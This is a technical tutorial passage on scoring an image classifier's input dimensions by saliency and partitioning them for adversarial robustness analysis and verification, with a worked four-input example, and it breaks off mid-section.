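# Using saliency to rank and partition a classifier's inputs for robustness analysis

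## Why robustness analysis ranks and groups input dimensions

Robustness analysis studies how far a classifier's input can change before the decision changes. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. A colour photograph of 112 by 112 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 37,632 in total, and no computer can try every combination of their values. Analysts therefore often score each number by how strongly it affects the decision, rank the numbers by score, and use the ranking to split the analysis into smaller pieces or to decide what to examine first.

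Each number in the list is an input dimension. One colour channel of one pixel is a dimension, so a colour pixel has three.

### Scores, margins and gradients

Write the input as x = (x1, ..., xn), with every value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier computes one score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its strongest rival:

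g(x) = score of the predicted class − highest score among the other classes.

To follow a decision as the input changes, we fix the predicted class at the one for the original input. The decision then holds as long as g stays positive, so we can track the sign of a single number, which is much easier to calculate with than labels.

The gradient of a score is a list of n numbers, one per input dimension. The i-th number is the rate at which the score changes when xi changes very slightly and the other dimensions stay fixed. If a score is 3·x1 − x2, its gradient is (3, −1) at every input, but a neural network's gradient can differ between inputs. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z for positive z. A network built from ReLUs is made of linear pieces, and its gradient at an input describes only the piece containing that input.

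A sensitivity score is any number that measures how much a change in one dimension can change the classifier's output. One example is the size of the dimension's gradient entry. The scores of all dimensions together form a saliency map, which people usually draw as a heat map over the picture.

### Distances and adversarial examples

"How far" needs a measure of distance. Three are in common use:

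- L0 is the number of dimensions that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the difference in each dimension, add the squares, take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest difference in any one dimension.

Raising one dimension by 0.3 and lowering another by 0.4 gives a change with L0 distance 2, L2 distance 0.5 and L-infinity distance 0.4. The choice of distance matters a lot. Turning one black pixel white is a tiny change in L0 and the largest possible change in L-infinity, while brightening a whole picture imperceptibly is the reverse.

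An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the classifier assigns to a different class. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) adds the condition that a human would still give the changed input its old label, and notes that no adversary need be involved. In practice, a small distance from the original input serves as a proxy for the human's judgement. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a traffic sign whose label changes from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" after a change of L2 distance 0.88. The paper also tests a network that won a public competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard pictures. Its inputs have the 37,632 dimensions mentioned above, and changing 4.85 of them on average was enough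 to change the classification.

The maximum safe radius of an input is the distance to its nearest adversarial example, so every closer point gets the same label as the input. Estimating the radius from above is comparatively easy because any adversarial example gives an upper bound. If one lies at distance 2, the radius is at most 2. Estimating it from below requires ruling out adversarial examples everywhere inside a ball around the input, which contains infinitely many points.

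### Why exhaustive checking fails

The infinite number of points to test is the lesser problem. If the rate at which the output can change has a known upper limit, called a Lipschitz constant, then testing a fine enough grid of points is sufficient, because the output can change only slightly between neighbouring points. Wu and colleagues prove this for L2, L-infinity and some related distances, but not for L0.

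The problem is the size of the grid. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions. Ten values per dimension give 10^784 grid points, and even two values give 2^784, or about 10^236. Ten values would also be too coarse. On a grid with spacing τ in n dimensions, the center of a cell lies at L2 distance ½·√n·τ from the nearest grid point, which is 14τ for 784 dimensions. To bring every point within 0.1 of the grid, the spacing has to be about 0.007, which takes about 140 values per dimension. Extra dimensions therefore multiply the number of grid points and also require a finer grid.

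One can try to search the grid more cleverly by starting from the original input and changing one dimension by one step at a time. Wu and colleagues do this, treating the search as a two-player game. With n dimensions to choose from for each change, the tree of possible sequences of h changes has on the order of n^h nodes. They estimate that the tree has roughly 1000^20 (10^60) nodes for small images and 50000^100 for the larger ImageNet photographs.

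Counting changed dimensions instead of measuring distances does not make the problem much easier. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies the maximum safe radius in L0, proves that computing it is NP-hard, and works through sets of one dimension, then two, and so on. With n input dimensions, the number of sets of size t grows like n^t. The handwritten digit has 784 sets of one dimension, about 307,000 pairs and about 80 million triples, and each set requires solving a separate optimisation problem.

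Probably no algorithm can avoid the explosion if it must give exact answers in the worst case. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study whether the output of a ReLU network ever rises above zero. A robustness question takes this form if the output is the rival class's lead. The obvious method is to check each flat piece of the network, but its running time has the number of input dimensions in the exponent. They prove that this method is essentially the best possible, even for networks with a single hidden layer, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the widely held conjecture that a standard problem in logic, 3-SAT, takes exponential time).

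A little random noise in a network's weights does not always make exact verification easy, so the difficulty does not come only from precisely balanced weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that, under another standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network, even after random noise of size 1/2048 has shifted every weight. The theorem concerns the worst-case starting network and leaves open how hard a typical trained network is to verify.

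Neural network verification is easier in practice than in the worst case, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as an open problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the output, layer by layer, for a whole range of inputs at once instead of enumerating them. Where the limits are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the problem into cases and bounds each separately.

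In all of these results, the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of dimensions. An analysis can therefore save a lot of computation by handling fewer dimensions at a time or by reaching the important ones early.

### What a partition is

Let P be the set of all input dimensions. A partition of P is a collection of parts P1, ..., Pm such that

- every dimension belongs to some part: P1 ∪ ... ∪ Pm = P, and
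- no dimension belongs to two parts: Pi ∩ Pj = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

With four dimensions, the sets {1}, {2} and {3, 4} form a partition. The sets {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4} do not, because dimension 2 appears twice, and neither do {1} and {2, 3}, because dimension 4 is missing. Wu and colleagues use the same definition but call each part a "feature", a word other authors use for a single dimension.

Partitioning the input dimensions can greatly reduce the number of combinations to check. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that it turns one problem of size 2^(d1 + ... + dm) into m problems of sizes 2^d1, ..., 2^dm. For example, twenty dimensions with two values each have 1,048,576 combinations, while four groups of five have 4 × 32 = 128 in total.

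The 128 tests leave out every combination that changes two parts at once, and an adversarial example may need such a combination. Huang and colleagues justify testing the parts separately by assuming that they are independent, so that one can change them one by one in any order. Whether this assumption holds depends on the classifier and on how the dimensions are partitioned. A partition by definition puts every dimension in exactly one part, but that does not make the parts independent.

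### Three uses of a ranking

Researchers use rankings of input dimensions for grouping, cutting and ordering. It helps to distinguish these uses because a bad ranking causes different problems in each.

Grouping turns the ranking into a partition. Wu and colleagues measure how sensitive the classification is to each pixel, rank the pixels, and separate them into a few disjoint sets. They divided a 32 by 32 picture of a ship into ten parts, from the most influential pixels in part 1 to the least influential in part 10, and then asked how much change within each part it takes to alter the label. The maximum safe radius of the whole picture is the same under every partition, but the robustness of "part 4" depends on the ranking that produced it. If the ranking is poor, the measurement can still be correct, but it may describe a set of pixels that there was no reason to study.

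A formal verifier that cannot settle a whole range of inputs may use input splitting, which divides the range of one dimension, say 0 to 1, and treats the inputs from 0 to 0.5 and those from 0.5 to 1 as separate cases. If the decision holds in both halves, it holds in the whole range, whichever dimension the verifier splits. A bad choice of dimension therefore cannot produce a false proof, but it can waste a lot of time. Splitting every case in two, twenty times over, produces more than a million cases, and if the splits are on dimensions that hardly matter, the final bounds may be nearly as loose as the initial ones.

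Ranking input dimensions helps identify which ones a decision does not need. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) goes through the dimensions one at a time, using a verifier to check whether the decision still holds when the current dimension and all those already found irrelevant vary freely within a set limit. If it does, the current dimension joins the irrelevant ones. If not, it goes into the explanation, a set of dimensions that guarantees the decision when held fixed. The result is a partition of the dimensions that the verifier has checked. The order matters because each dimension allowed to vary leaves less room for later ones to vary without changing the decision, so different orders can give explanations of different size and shape. Later systems, including those in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025),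 keep this procedure but change the score used to order the dimensions.

### Where the idea came from

Grouping by saliency grew out of work by an overlapping set of researchers, most of them at Oxford. In 2016 Huang and colleagues split the region around an input into low-dimensional pieces so that they could search it exhaustively. They picked the dimensions whose values were furthest from their layer's average. They note in a footnote that they also tried derivatives, now a familiar way to get a saliency map, and found them less effective. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used the image instead of the network to guide their search. They ran SIFT, an older computer-vision method that finds visually distinctive spots, and concentrated their changes around those spots, which requires no access to the network's weights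 or gradients. In 2018 Wu and colleagues kept this as one option and added the saliency-guided partition. Their sensitivity measure, adapted from Ruan and colleagues, is the largest fall in the predicted class's confidence that changes to a dimension can cause.

### A four-input example

A classifier with four inputs is small enough to work through by hand, and it will serve as the running example. Each input lies between 0 and 1, and the margin of the predicted class is

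g(x) = 0.3 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 3·max(0, x3 + x4 − 1.5).

At the input under study, x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the last three terms are zero and g = 0.3, so the decision holds.

The constant 0.3 is the predicted class's lead at this input. The x1 term is linear, so the margin rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in x1 and falls by the same amount for each unit decrease. The x2 term is a ReLU that is zero until x2 passes 0.6, after which the margin falls by 2 for each further unit. The last term is zero until the sum of x3 and x4 passes 1.5, after which the margin falls by 3 for each further unit of the sum. The effect of raising x3 therefore depends on the value of x4, and vice versa.

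## Computing a sensitivity score for each input dimension

To rank input dimensions, an analyst first scores each one, and there are two main ways to do this. Gradient methods differentiate the classifier's output, either at the input or at several other points. Finite-change methods change a dimension's value by a definite amount, run the classifier again and record how much the output changed. Gradients usually take much less computation, but finite changes are closer to what an attacker does. Formal verifiers also have their own scores, such as the smear value (a bound on the gradient multiplied by the width of the dimension's range) and scores from bound propagation.

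The computation needed for a score is easiest to count in passes. A forward pass runs the network once. A backward pass, also called backpropagation, works from the output back to the input and gives the derivatives for all input dimensions at once. It takes a small multiple of the computation of a forward pass.

### The gradient at one input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a class score. They start from a linear classifier, S(x) = w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn + b, where the size of wi plainly measures how much dimension i matters. A neural network is not linear, but near a given input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the entries of the gradient. Their sensitivity score is therefore

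|∂S/∂xi|, evaluated at the input.

A pixel has a high sensitivity score if a small change to it changes the class score a lot. One backward pass computes the sensitivity scores for all input dimensions, whether there are 784 or 37,632.

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, drawing a box around the region that each map picked out. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had trained their network only on labels, not locations. So large gradients tend to fall on the object. The competition did not measure how much the input can change before the decision does.

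A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input value, xi · ∂S/∂xi. In a linear classifier with b = 0, these products add up to the class score, so each is one dimension's contribution to it. But *SmoothGrad* (2017) points out that a dimension with value 0 always scores 0, however steep the gradient. If black is 0, every pixel of a black ball on a white background scores 0. This matters for robustness because an attacker can turn a black pixel white.

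### Averaging over noisy copies

A network's gradient can change sharply between nearly identical inputs, which makes the plain map look speckled. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced in the paper of that name, averages the gradient over m noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad score = (1/m) × the sum of ∂S/∂xi over the copies x + noise.

Each copy of the input has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added independently to each dimension. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that a σ of 10% to 20% of the input range best balanced clean maps against sharp ones, and that using more than 50 copies brought little improvement. Using 50 copies takes about 50 backward passes. The paper's evaluation of the maps was largely visual, so these settings may not be the best ones for a ranking. For robustness analysis, σ also determines how far from the input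 a change in slope can affect the score.

Some of the noisy copies have values that no real input could have. For example, a black pixel has the minimum value, 0, so half of its noisy values are negative. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad maps to such samples, reports a contribution of up to 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, which combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad.

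### Adding up gradients along a path

The gradient with respect to an input dimension can be zero even when that dimension has had a large effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For pictures they suggest an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each dimension has covered:

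IGi = (xi − bi) × ∫ ∂g/∂xi (b + α(x − b)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In the one-dimensional example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in f. In general, the scores of all dimensions add up to g(x) − g(b), a property called completeness. In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points bring the sum within 5% of the integral, with one backward pass per point.

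The weakness of this method is the choice of baseline, which *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* calls an open research question. An all-black baseline has the same problem as gradient times input, because a black pixel has xi − bi = 0 and so scores 0 regardless of how the classifier uses it.

Integrated gradients also depends on the choice of a straight path from baseline to input. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), it assigns the whole change of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along that path. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics switches the dimensions from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all possible orders, which gives each dimension ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", but they object that Shapley-Shubik takes too much computation. A picture with 10,000 dimensions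 has 10,000! orders, and a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

They also argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable dimensions alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later authors found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under four other sets of axioms. These results do not make the method a measure of robustness, because the axioms concern how to divide the difference between g(x) and g(b) fairly, while an attacker starts from x and may move away from b.

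### A saliency map built for attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed a score for choosing which dimensions to change in an attack. Their method is now known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. The attacker picks a target class t and looks for dimensions that raise the output for t while lowering the outputs for the other classes. This takes the gradients of all the class outputs, which together form a table called the Jacobian. Write Fj for the output for class j, Ti for ∂Ft/∂xi, and Oi for the sum of ∂Fj/∂xi over all classes j other than t. The score, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets it out, is

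- 0 if Ti < 0 or Oi > 0,
- Ti × |Oi| otherwise.

This map ranks the input dimensions whose values the attack could increase. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a companion map, with the two sign conditions reversed, for values to decrease. The attack changes the top-scoring dimensions, removes them from the search, recomputes the map and repeats these steps until the label changes. The ranking therefore changes during the attack, but partitioning the inputs requires a fixed ranking.

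The formula behaves differently depending on whether F gives logits or probabilities. Networks usually compute raw scores, called logits, and then convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that the original attack used logits for F, while the researchers Carlini and Wagner used softmax probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the target class gains, the other classes lose, and Oi = −Ti. The score then reduces to Ti², so the other classes add information to the ranking only when F gives logits.

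Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early network for handwritten digits. The attack reached the chosen target class in 97.10% of cases and changed 4.02% of the input dimensions on average, or about 32 of 784. The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights. Each saliency map takes one backward pass per class, and the attack needs a new map at every step. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduces variants that do not require a chosen target class.

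### Changing a value and running the classifier again

The simplest finite-change score deletes a dimension by setting it to 0 and records the fall in the output:

g(x) − g(x with xi set to 0).

Reversal replaces xi by 1 − xi instead, which swaps black and white. The explanation system VeriX uses scores of this kind to choose its traversal order. Each dimension takes one forward pass, so a handwritten digit needs 784 and the traffic-light picture 37,632. Deletion, like gradient times input, gives a score of 0 to any dimension that is already 0. Reversal works well there but gives a score of 0 to a dimension at 0.5. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered patches of a picture to see which parts mattered. That takes fewer forward passes but doesn't give separate scores for the pixels within a patch.

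A single replacement value may miss the one that does the damage. Ruan and colleagues avoid this by trying many values. Their tool L0-TRE computes what they call subspace sensitivity. For a single dimension i, this is

c(x) − the lowest value of c as xi runs from 0 to 1 with all other dimensions fixed,

where c is the classifier's confidence in the class it originally predicted. The score is never negative, because the original value of xi is among those allowed. L0-TRE approximates the minimum by testing 1/ε values of xi, and in the experiments on digits ε was 0.25, which gives four values.

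Twenty digits pose 15,680 one-dimensional minimisation problems, one for each dimension of each picture. L0-TRE solves them together in one batch:

1. For each picture and each dimension, it makes one copy of the picture per grid value and changes only that dimension.
2. It stacks all the copies into one array, 62,720 of them for twenty digits and four grid values, and passes the array through the network in a single call.
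3. It sorts the resulting confidences by picture and dimension and takes the lowest in each group.
4. It subtracts each minimum from the picture's original confidence.

Graphics processors are good at this kind of work. Ruan and colleagues measured a 38-fold speed-up on a digit network and a 93-fold speed-up on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Batching still requires the same number of copies, and memory limits how many fit into one call.

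The grid also gives an error bound. If the confidence has Lipschitz constant K, the true minimum is at most K·ε/2 below the lowest value on the grid, so the measured score is too low by at most that amount. Two dimensions are therefore certain to be in the right order if their measured scores differ by more than K·ε/2, but may be in the wrong order if the scores are closer. None of the gradient scores above has a comparable guarantee for finite changes.

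Subspace sensitivity is also defined for sets of dimensions that vary together, but the number of copies required grows steeply with the size of the set. For one digit, testing each dimension at four values takes 3,136 copies. Testing all 306,936 pairs of dimensions takes sixteen copies per pair, or about 4.9 million in total.

The best-known saliency-guided partition, in Wu and colleagues' tool DeepGame, uses an adapted version of the L0-TRE score, not a gradient. Readers can easily miss this because many associate "saliency" with gradient maps. Evidence for or against the reliability of gradient maps therefore does not automatically apply to DeepGame's partition.

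Wu and colleagues also compared attack tools on the first 1,000 test images of two data sets. To change the label of a digit, L0-TRE altered 10.85 pixels on average and JSMA altered 33.86. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 2.62 and 19.61. This suggests that finite changes are better than gradients at finding the pixels that matter to an attacker. But the tools also differ in how they choose new values and remove unnecessary changes afterwards, so the difference in scoring may not explain the whole gap.

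### Scoring the four-input classifier

The running example has the margin

g(x) = 0.3 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 3·max(0, x3 + x4 − 1.5)

and the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where g = 0.3. The table applies the scores to this margin. The last column gives the dimension with the largest score, ignoring signs.

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 |
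| Gradient times input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.32 | −0.001 | −0.001 | x1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.62 | −0.12 | −0.12 | x2 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 |
| Integrated gradients, all-one baseline | −0.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | x2 |
| Deletion | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 |
| Reversal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Largest fall over the full range | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | x2 |

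At the input, x2 is below 0.6 and x3 + x4 is below 1.5, so both ReLU terms are flat and only x1 has a nonzero gradient. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and some of these copies exceed the thresholds. When σ is 0.1, x2 exceeds 0.6 in about 16% of the copies, and its average slope is 0.16 × (−2) = −0.32. When σ is 0.2, that share is about 31%, and x2 overtakes x1 in the ranking. Both values of σ are within the recommended range.

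The integrated gradients path from the all-zero baseline to the input never crosses a threshold. On the path from the all-one baseline, every dimension falls from 1 to 0.5. x2 stays above 0.6 for the first 80% of this path, so its average slope is 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6, and multiplying by the change of −0.5 gives a score of 0.8. The sum x3 + x4 stays above 1.5 for the first half of the path, so x3 and x4 each score 0.5 × (−3) × (−0.5) = 0.75. The four scores add up to 2.05, which equals the change in g from −1.75 at the baseline to 0.3 at the input, as completeness requires.

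Trying every value of each dimension finds the largest fall in the margin that dimension can cause. Lowering x1 to 0 reduces the margin by 0.25, to 0.05. Raising x2 to 1 reduces it by 0.8 and changes the decision. Raising either x3 or x4 alone to 1 brings x3 + x4 to exactly 1.5, where the last term is still zero. Raising both to 1 reduces the margin by 1.5, more than changing any other pair, but a score computed for single dimensions doesn't include this joint effect.

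A coarse grid would make these numbers less accurate. If the four grid values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the largest fall found for x2 is 0.55 instead of 0.8. The error of 0.25 equals the bound K·ε/2, with K = 2 and ε = 0.25. The ranking does not change in this case.

JSMA needs separate class scores, so suppose there are two classes, the predicted one with score g/2 and the other with score −g/2. With the other class as the target, the saliency map for increasing dimensions is all zeros, and the map for decreasing them is (0.0625, 0, 0, 0). The attack lowers x1 to 0 and then stops because no dimension has a positive score. This does not change the classifier's decision, although raising x2 slightly above 0.75 in the original input would have.

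Whether x1 or x2 should rank first depends on how far an attacker may change each dimension. If the limit is 0.1, x2 cannot get past its threshold, so only x1 has any effect and the gradient ranking is right. For a larger limit δ, the largest fall is 0.5δ for x1 and 2(δ − 0.1) for x2. The two are equal at δ ≈ 0.133, and beyond that x2 ranks first. L0-TRE searches the full range because L0 does not limit how far each dimension moves. For an L-infinity analysis, the score should search only the range that the analysis permits.

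### Raw score, probability or margin

Each of these scores measures a change in an output that the analyst must choose. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score. They explained this choice when describing a related technique, which generates an image with a high score for a given class. A softmax probability can be raised just by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted to isolate the class in question. Ignoring the other classes is a disadvantage for robustness analysis. If raising x2 leaves the predicted class's score unchanged but raises a rival's, the sensitivity computed from the raw score is zero even though x2 can change the decision.

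Softmax probabilities take the other classes' scores into account but flatten out when the classifier is confident. With two classes, the probability p of the predicted class has derivative p(1 − p) · ∂g/∂xi, where g is the margin. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every dimension of a single input, so probability and margin rank that input's dimensions identically. But the factor is about 0.24 at a margin of 0.3 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so scores are hard to compare across inputs, and rounding errors can swamp the smallest ones.

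With three or more classes, probability and margin can rank dimensions differently. Suppose the confidences are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Changing one dimension turns them into 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while changing another turns them into 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first change causes the larger fall in confidence, but only the second changes the label. In L0-TRE, this affects not only the ranking but also the test for whether changing a single dimension can alter the label, because Ruan and colleagues check only the input with the largest fall in confidence. That check is sufficient with two classes, but here it would miss the adversarial example.

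The margin avoids the problem because the label changes exactly when the margin falls by more than its current value. It therefore seems the best default for rankings used in robustness analysis.

### Signs and colour channels

A signed gradient shows whether increasing an input dimension raises or lowers the output, and how strongly. Its absolute value shows only the strength. *SmoothGrad* reports that the better choice for display depends on the data. Signs are informative for handwritten digits, where the strokes are always white on black. Absolute values give clearer maps for photographs, perhaps because an object can be lighter or darker than its background.

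An attacker can usually raise or lower an input, so absolute values suit robustness analysis, except when an input is at the end of its range. If x1 were 0 in the running example, its gradient would still be 0.5, but x1 could only rise, which would strengthen the decision. The absolute gradient would rank x1 first even though no permitted change to it could weaken the decision. Finite-change scores avoid this error because they are computed only from permitted values.

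Computing one score per pixel requires combining the scores of its colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute gradient among the three channels, but other rules can reverse the order of two pixels. Suppose pixel A has channel gradients 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1, and pixel B has 0.4, 0 and 0. Pixel B ranks higher by largest absolute value (0.4 to 0.3) and by the sum of signed values (0.4 to 0.1), but pixel A ranks higher by the sum of absolute values (0.7 to 0.4).

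Each rule corresponds to a different attack. The largest absolute value fits an attacker who may change only one channel. The sum of absolute values fits an attacker who may change all three channels independently by the same amount, and the signed sum fits one who can only brighten or darken the pixel as a whole. DeepGame works on single channels, so it doesn't need a rule, although Wu and colleagues count changed pixels when they compare it with other tools. If channels are scored separately, the red and green values of one pixel may end up in different parts of the partition.

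### Dimensions with different units

Unlike pixels, the columns of a table often have different scales. ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, takes a distance in feet, two angles in radians and two speeds. Comparing the plain gradients of these inputs means comparing the effect of one foot with the effect of one radian, which is meaningless. In *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) accounted for these differences by sampling the inputs at regular steps of different sizes. For one safety property, they used steps of 10,000 for the distance, 1 for the angles and 500 for the speeds.

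Rescaling a dimension changes its gradient inversely. If a distance is given in kilometres instead of metres, the number becomes 1,000 times smaller and the gradient 1,000 times larger, so the dimension may move to the top of the ranking even though the classifier hasn't changed. Gradient times input is unaffected by rescaling because the two factors cancel, but it does change when the zero point shifts, as in a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients is unaffected by both kinds of conversion as long as the baseline is converted too. Rescaling every dimension to run from 0 to 1 removes the dependence on units but makes the scores depend on the chosen limits, so a single extreme value in the data can stretch a dimension's range and inflate its gradient.

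Naseer and colleagues also analysed two medical classifiers, one that uses five genetic attributes to distinguish two types of leukaemia and one that predicts heart disease. They expressed changes as percentages, which makes attributes with different units comparable. They call an input insensitive if no change to it within the limits alters the classification. To estimate sensitivity, they collected combinations of changes that led to a wrong label, using a model checker, a program that searches systematically for violations of a stated property. They then looked at each input's share in those combinations.

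For the fifth attribute in the leukaemia data, almost all of the harmful combinations involved a decrease. An earlier version of the tool, which found fewer combinations in the same time, found none with an increase, but the faster version found a few. A score based on collected failures can therefore understate sensitivity if the search stops early.

Such combinations can also make an input with no effect look sensitive, because its changes accompany harmful changes to other inputs. Naseer and colleagues describe one heart-disease input as sensitive in both directions because the failures included both increases and decreases in it, but an input with no effect would show the same pattern. Changing only the heart-disease input would tell the two cases apart.

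The heart-disease data also mix continuous measurements with discrete attributes, and Naseer and colleagues changed only the continuous ones because they reasoned that real noise is more likely to affect them. A gradient is of little use for a discrete attribute because, if the only permitted values are 0 and 1, the slope at 0 describes inputs that cannot occur. A finite-change score can instead be computed by switching the attribute from one permitted value to another.

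## Turning a ranking into a partition

Once every input dimension has a sensitivity score, partitioning the dimensions takes little further computation. The analyst sorts them from highest score to lowest and cuts the sorted list into a chosen number of consecutive parts. The cut points matter more than the sorting because they determine which dimensions can change together in the later analysis and how long that analysis takes.

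### Where to cut

The simplest rule makes all parts the same size, to within one dimension. Cutting the 784 dimensions of a handwritten digit into ten parts gives four of 79 and six of 78. The sizes are known in advance, but a cut may fall between two dimensions with almost identical scores.

Score thresholds avoid this by putting all dimensions with scores in a given range into the same part. The analyst then can't directly control the size of each part. If a few dimensions have large scores and most have scores near zero, the bottom part will contain nearly everything.

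A wide gap in the sorted scores is a good place for a threshold. With the finite-change score of Ruan and colleagues, if the gap is wider than the error bound K·ε/2, every dimension is on the correct side of the threshold, even if the order within each part is wrong.

An analyst who cares only about the most influential dimensions can cut the ranking once, separating the top k from the rest. This produces a two-part partition, as long as the analysis covers both parts. Many analysts ignore the second part, which changes what they can conclude.

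Wu and colleagues' tool, DeepGame, divides an image's dimensions into ten parts. Besides the ship from CIFAR-10, they partitioned a "speed limit 70" sign from GTSRB, a dataset of more than 50,000 German traffic sign photographs, again numbering the parts from most to least influential. The ship image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so ten equal parts would have about 307 each. The partition depends only on the scores, so the dimensions in a part can lie anywhere in the image.

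### Part size and running time

If each dimension can take q values, a part with d dimensions has q^d combinations, so the largest part accounts for most of the combinations to test. Splitting twenty two-valued dimensions into parts of 2, 3, 5 and 10 gives 4 + 8 + 32 + 1,024 = 1,068 combinations, while four parts of five give 128. For a given number of parts, exhaustive testing therefore requires the fewest combinations when the parts are equal in size.

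Dividing a picture's dimensions into ten parts still leaves far too many combinations to test exhaustively. Even with only two values per dimension, a part of 78 dimensions has 2^78, or about 3 × 10^23, combinations. But partitioning does shorten a search that changes one dimension at a time. For an input with n dimensions, searching m equal parts separately reduces the number of sequences of h changes from about n^h to m × (n/m)^h, a reduction by a factor of m^(h−1). For ten parts and five changes, the factor is 10,000.

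With more parts, the analysis takes less work but covers fewer joint changes. A single part containing every dimension is the original problem. With n parts of one dimension each, testing is quick, but no test changes two dimensions together.

### Ties and other traps

Ties are common, especially at zero. Integrated gradients with an all-black baseline, for example, gives every black pixel a score of zero, and most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black. Suppose 600 of the 784 pixels tie at zero and the analyst divides the ranking into ten equal parts. Parts 4 to 10 then consist entirely of tied pixels. Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order, so part 4 would come from higher up in the picture than part 10, even though all their pixels have the same score.

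When dimensions have tied scores, the safest option is to keep them in one part and accept parts of unequal size. If that part is too large to analyse, a different score may separate its members. If it doesn't, the analyst can break the tie at random several times and see whether the results change. Rounding errors can make tied scores differ slightly, so it makes sense to treat scores within a small tolerance as equal.

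A partition also has to be disjoint and complete, and careless thresholds can violate either condition. If one part takes scores of at least 0.2 and the next takes scores of at most 0.2, a dimension scoring exactly 0.2 is in both, and if both inequalities are strict, it is in neither. Storing one part number per dimension, rather than a list of members per part, prevents both errors. With lists, it is enough to check that their sizes add up to n and that their union has n members. When the scores are per pixel, the partition must also assign all three colour channels of each pixel.

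### Two partitions of the four-input classifier

The running example has the margin

g(x) = 0.3 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 3·max(0, x3 + x4 − 1.5)

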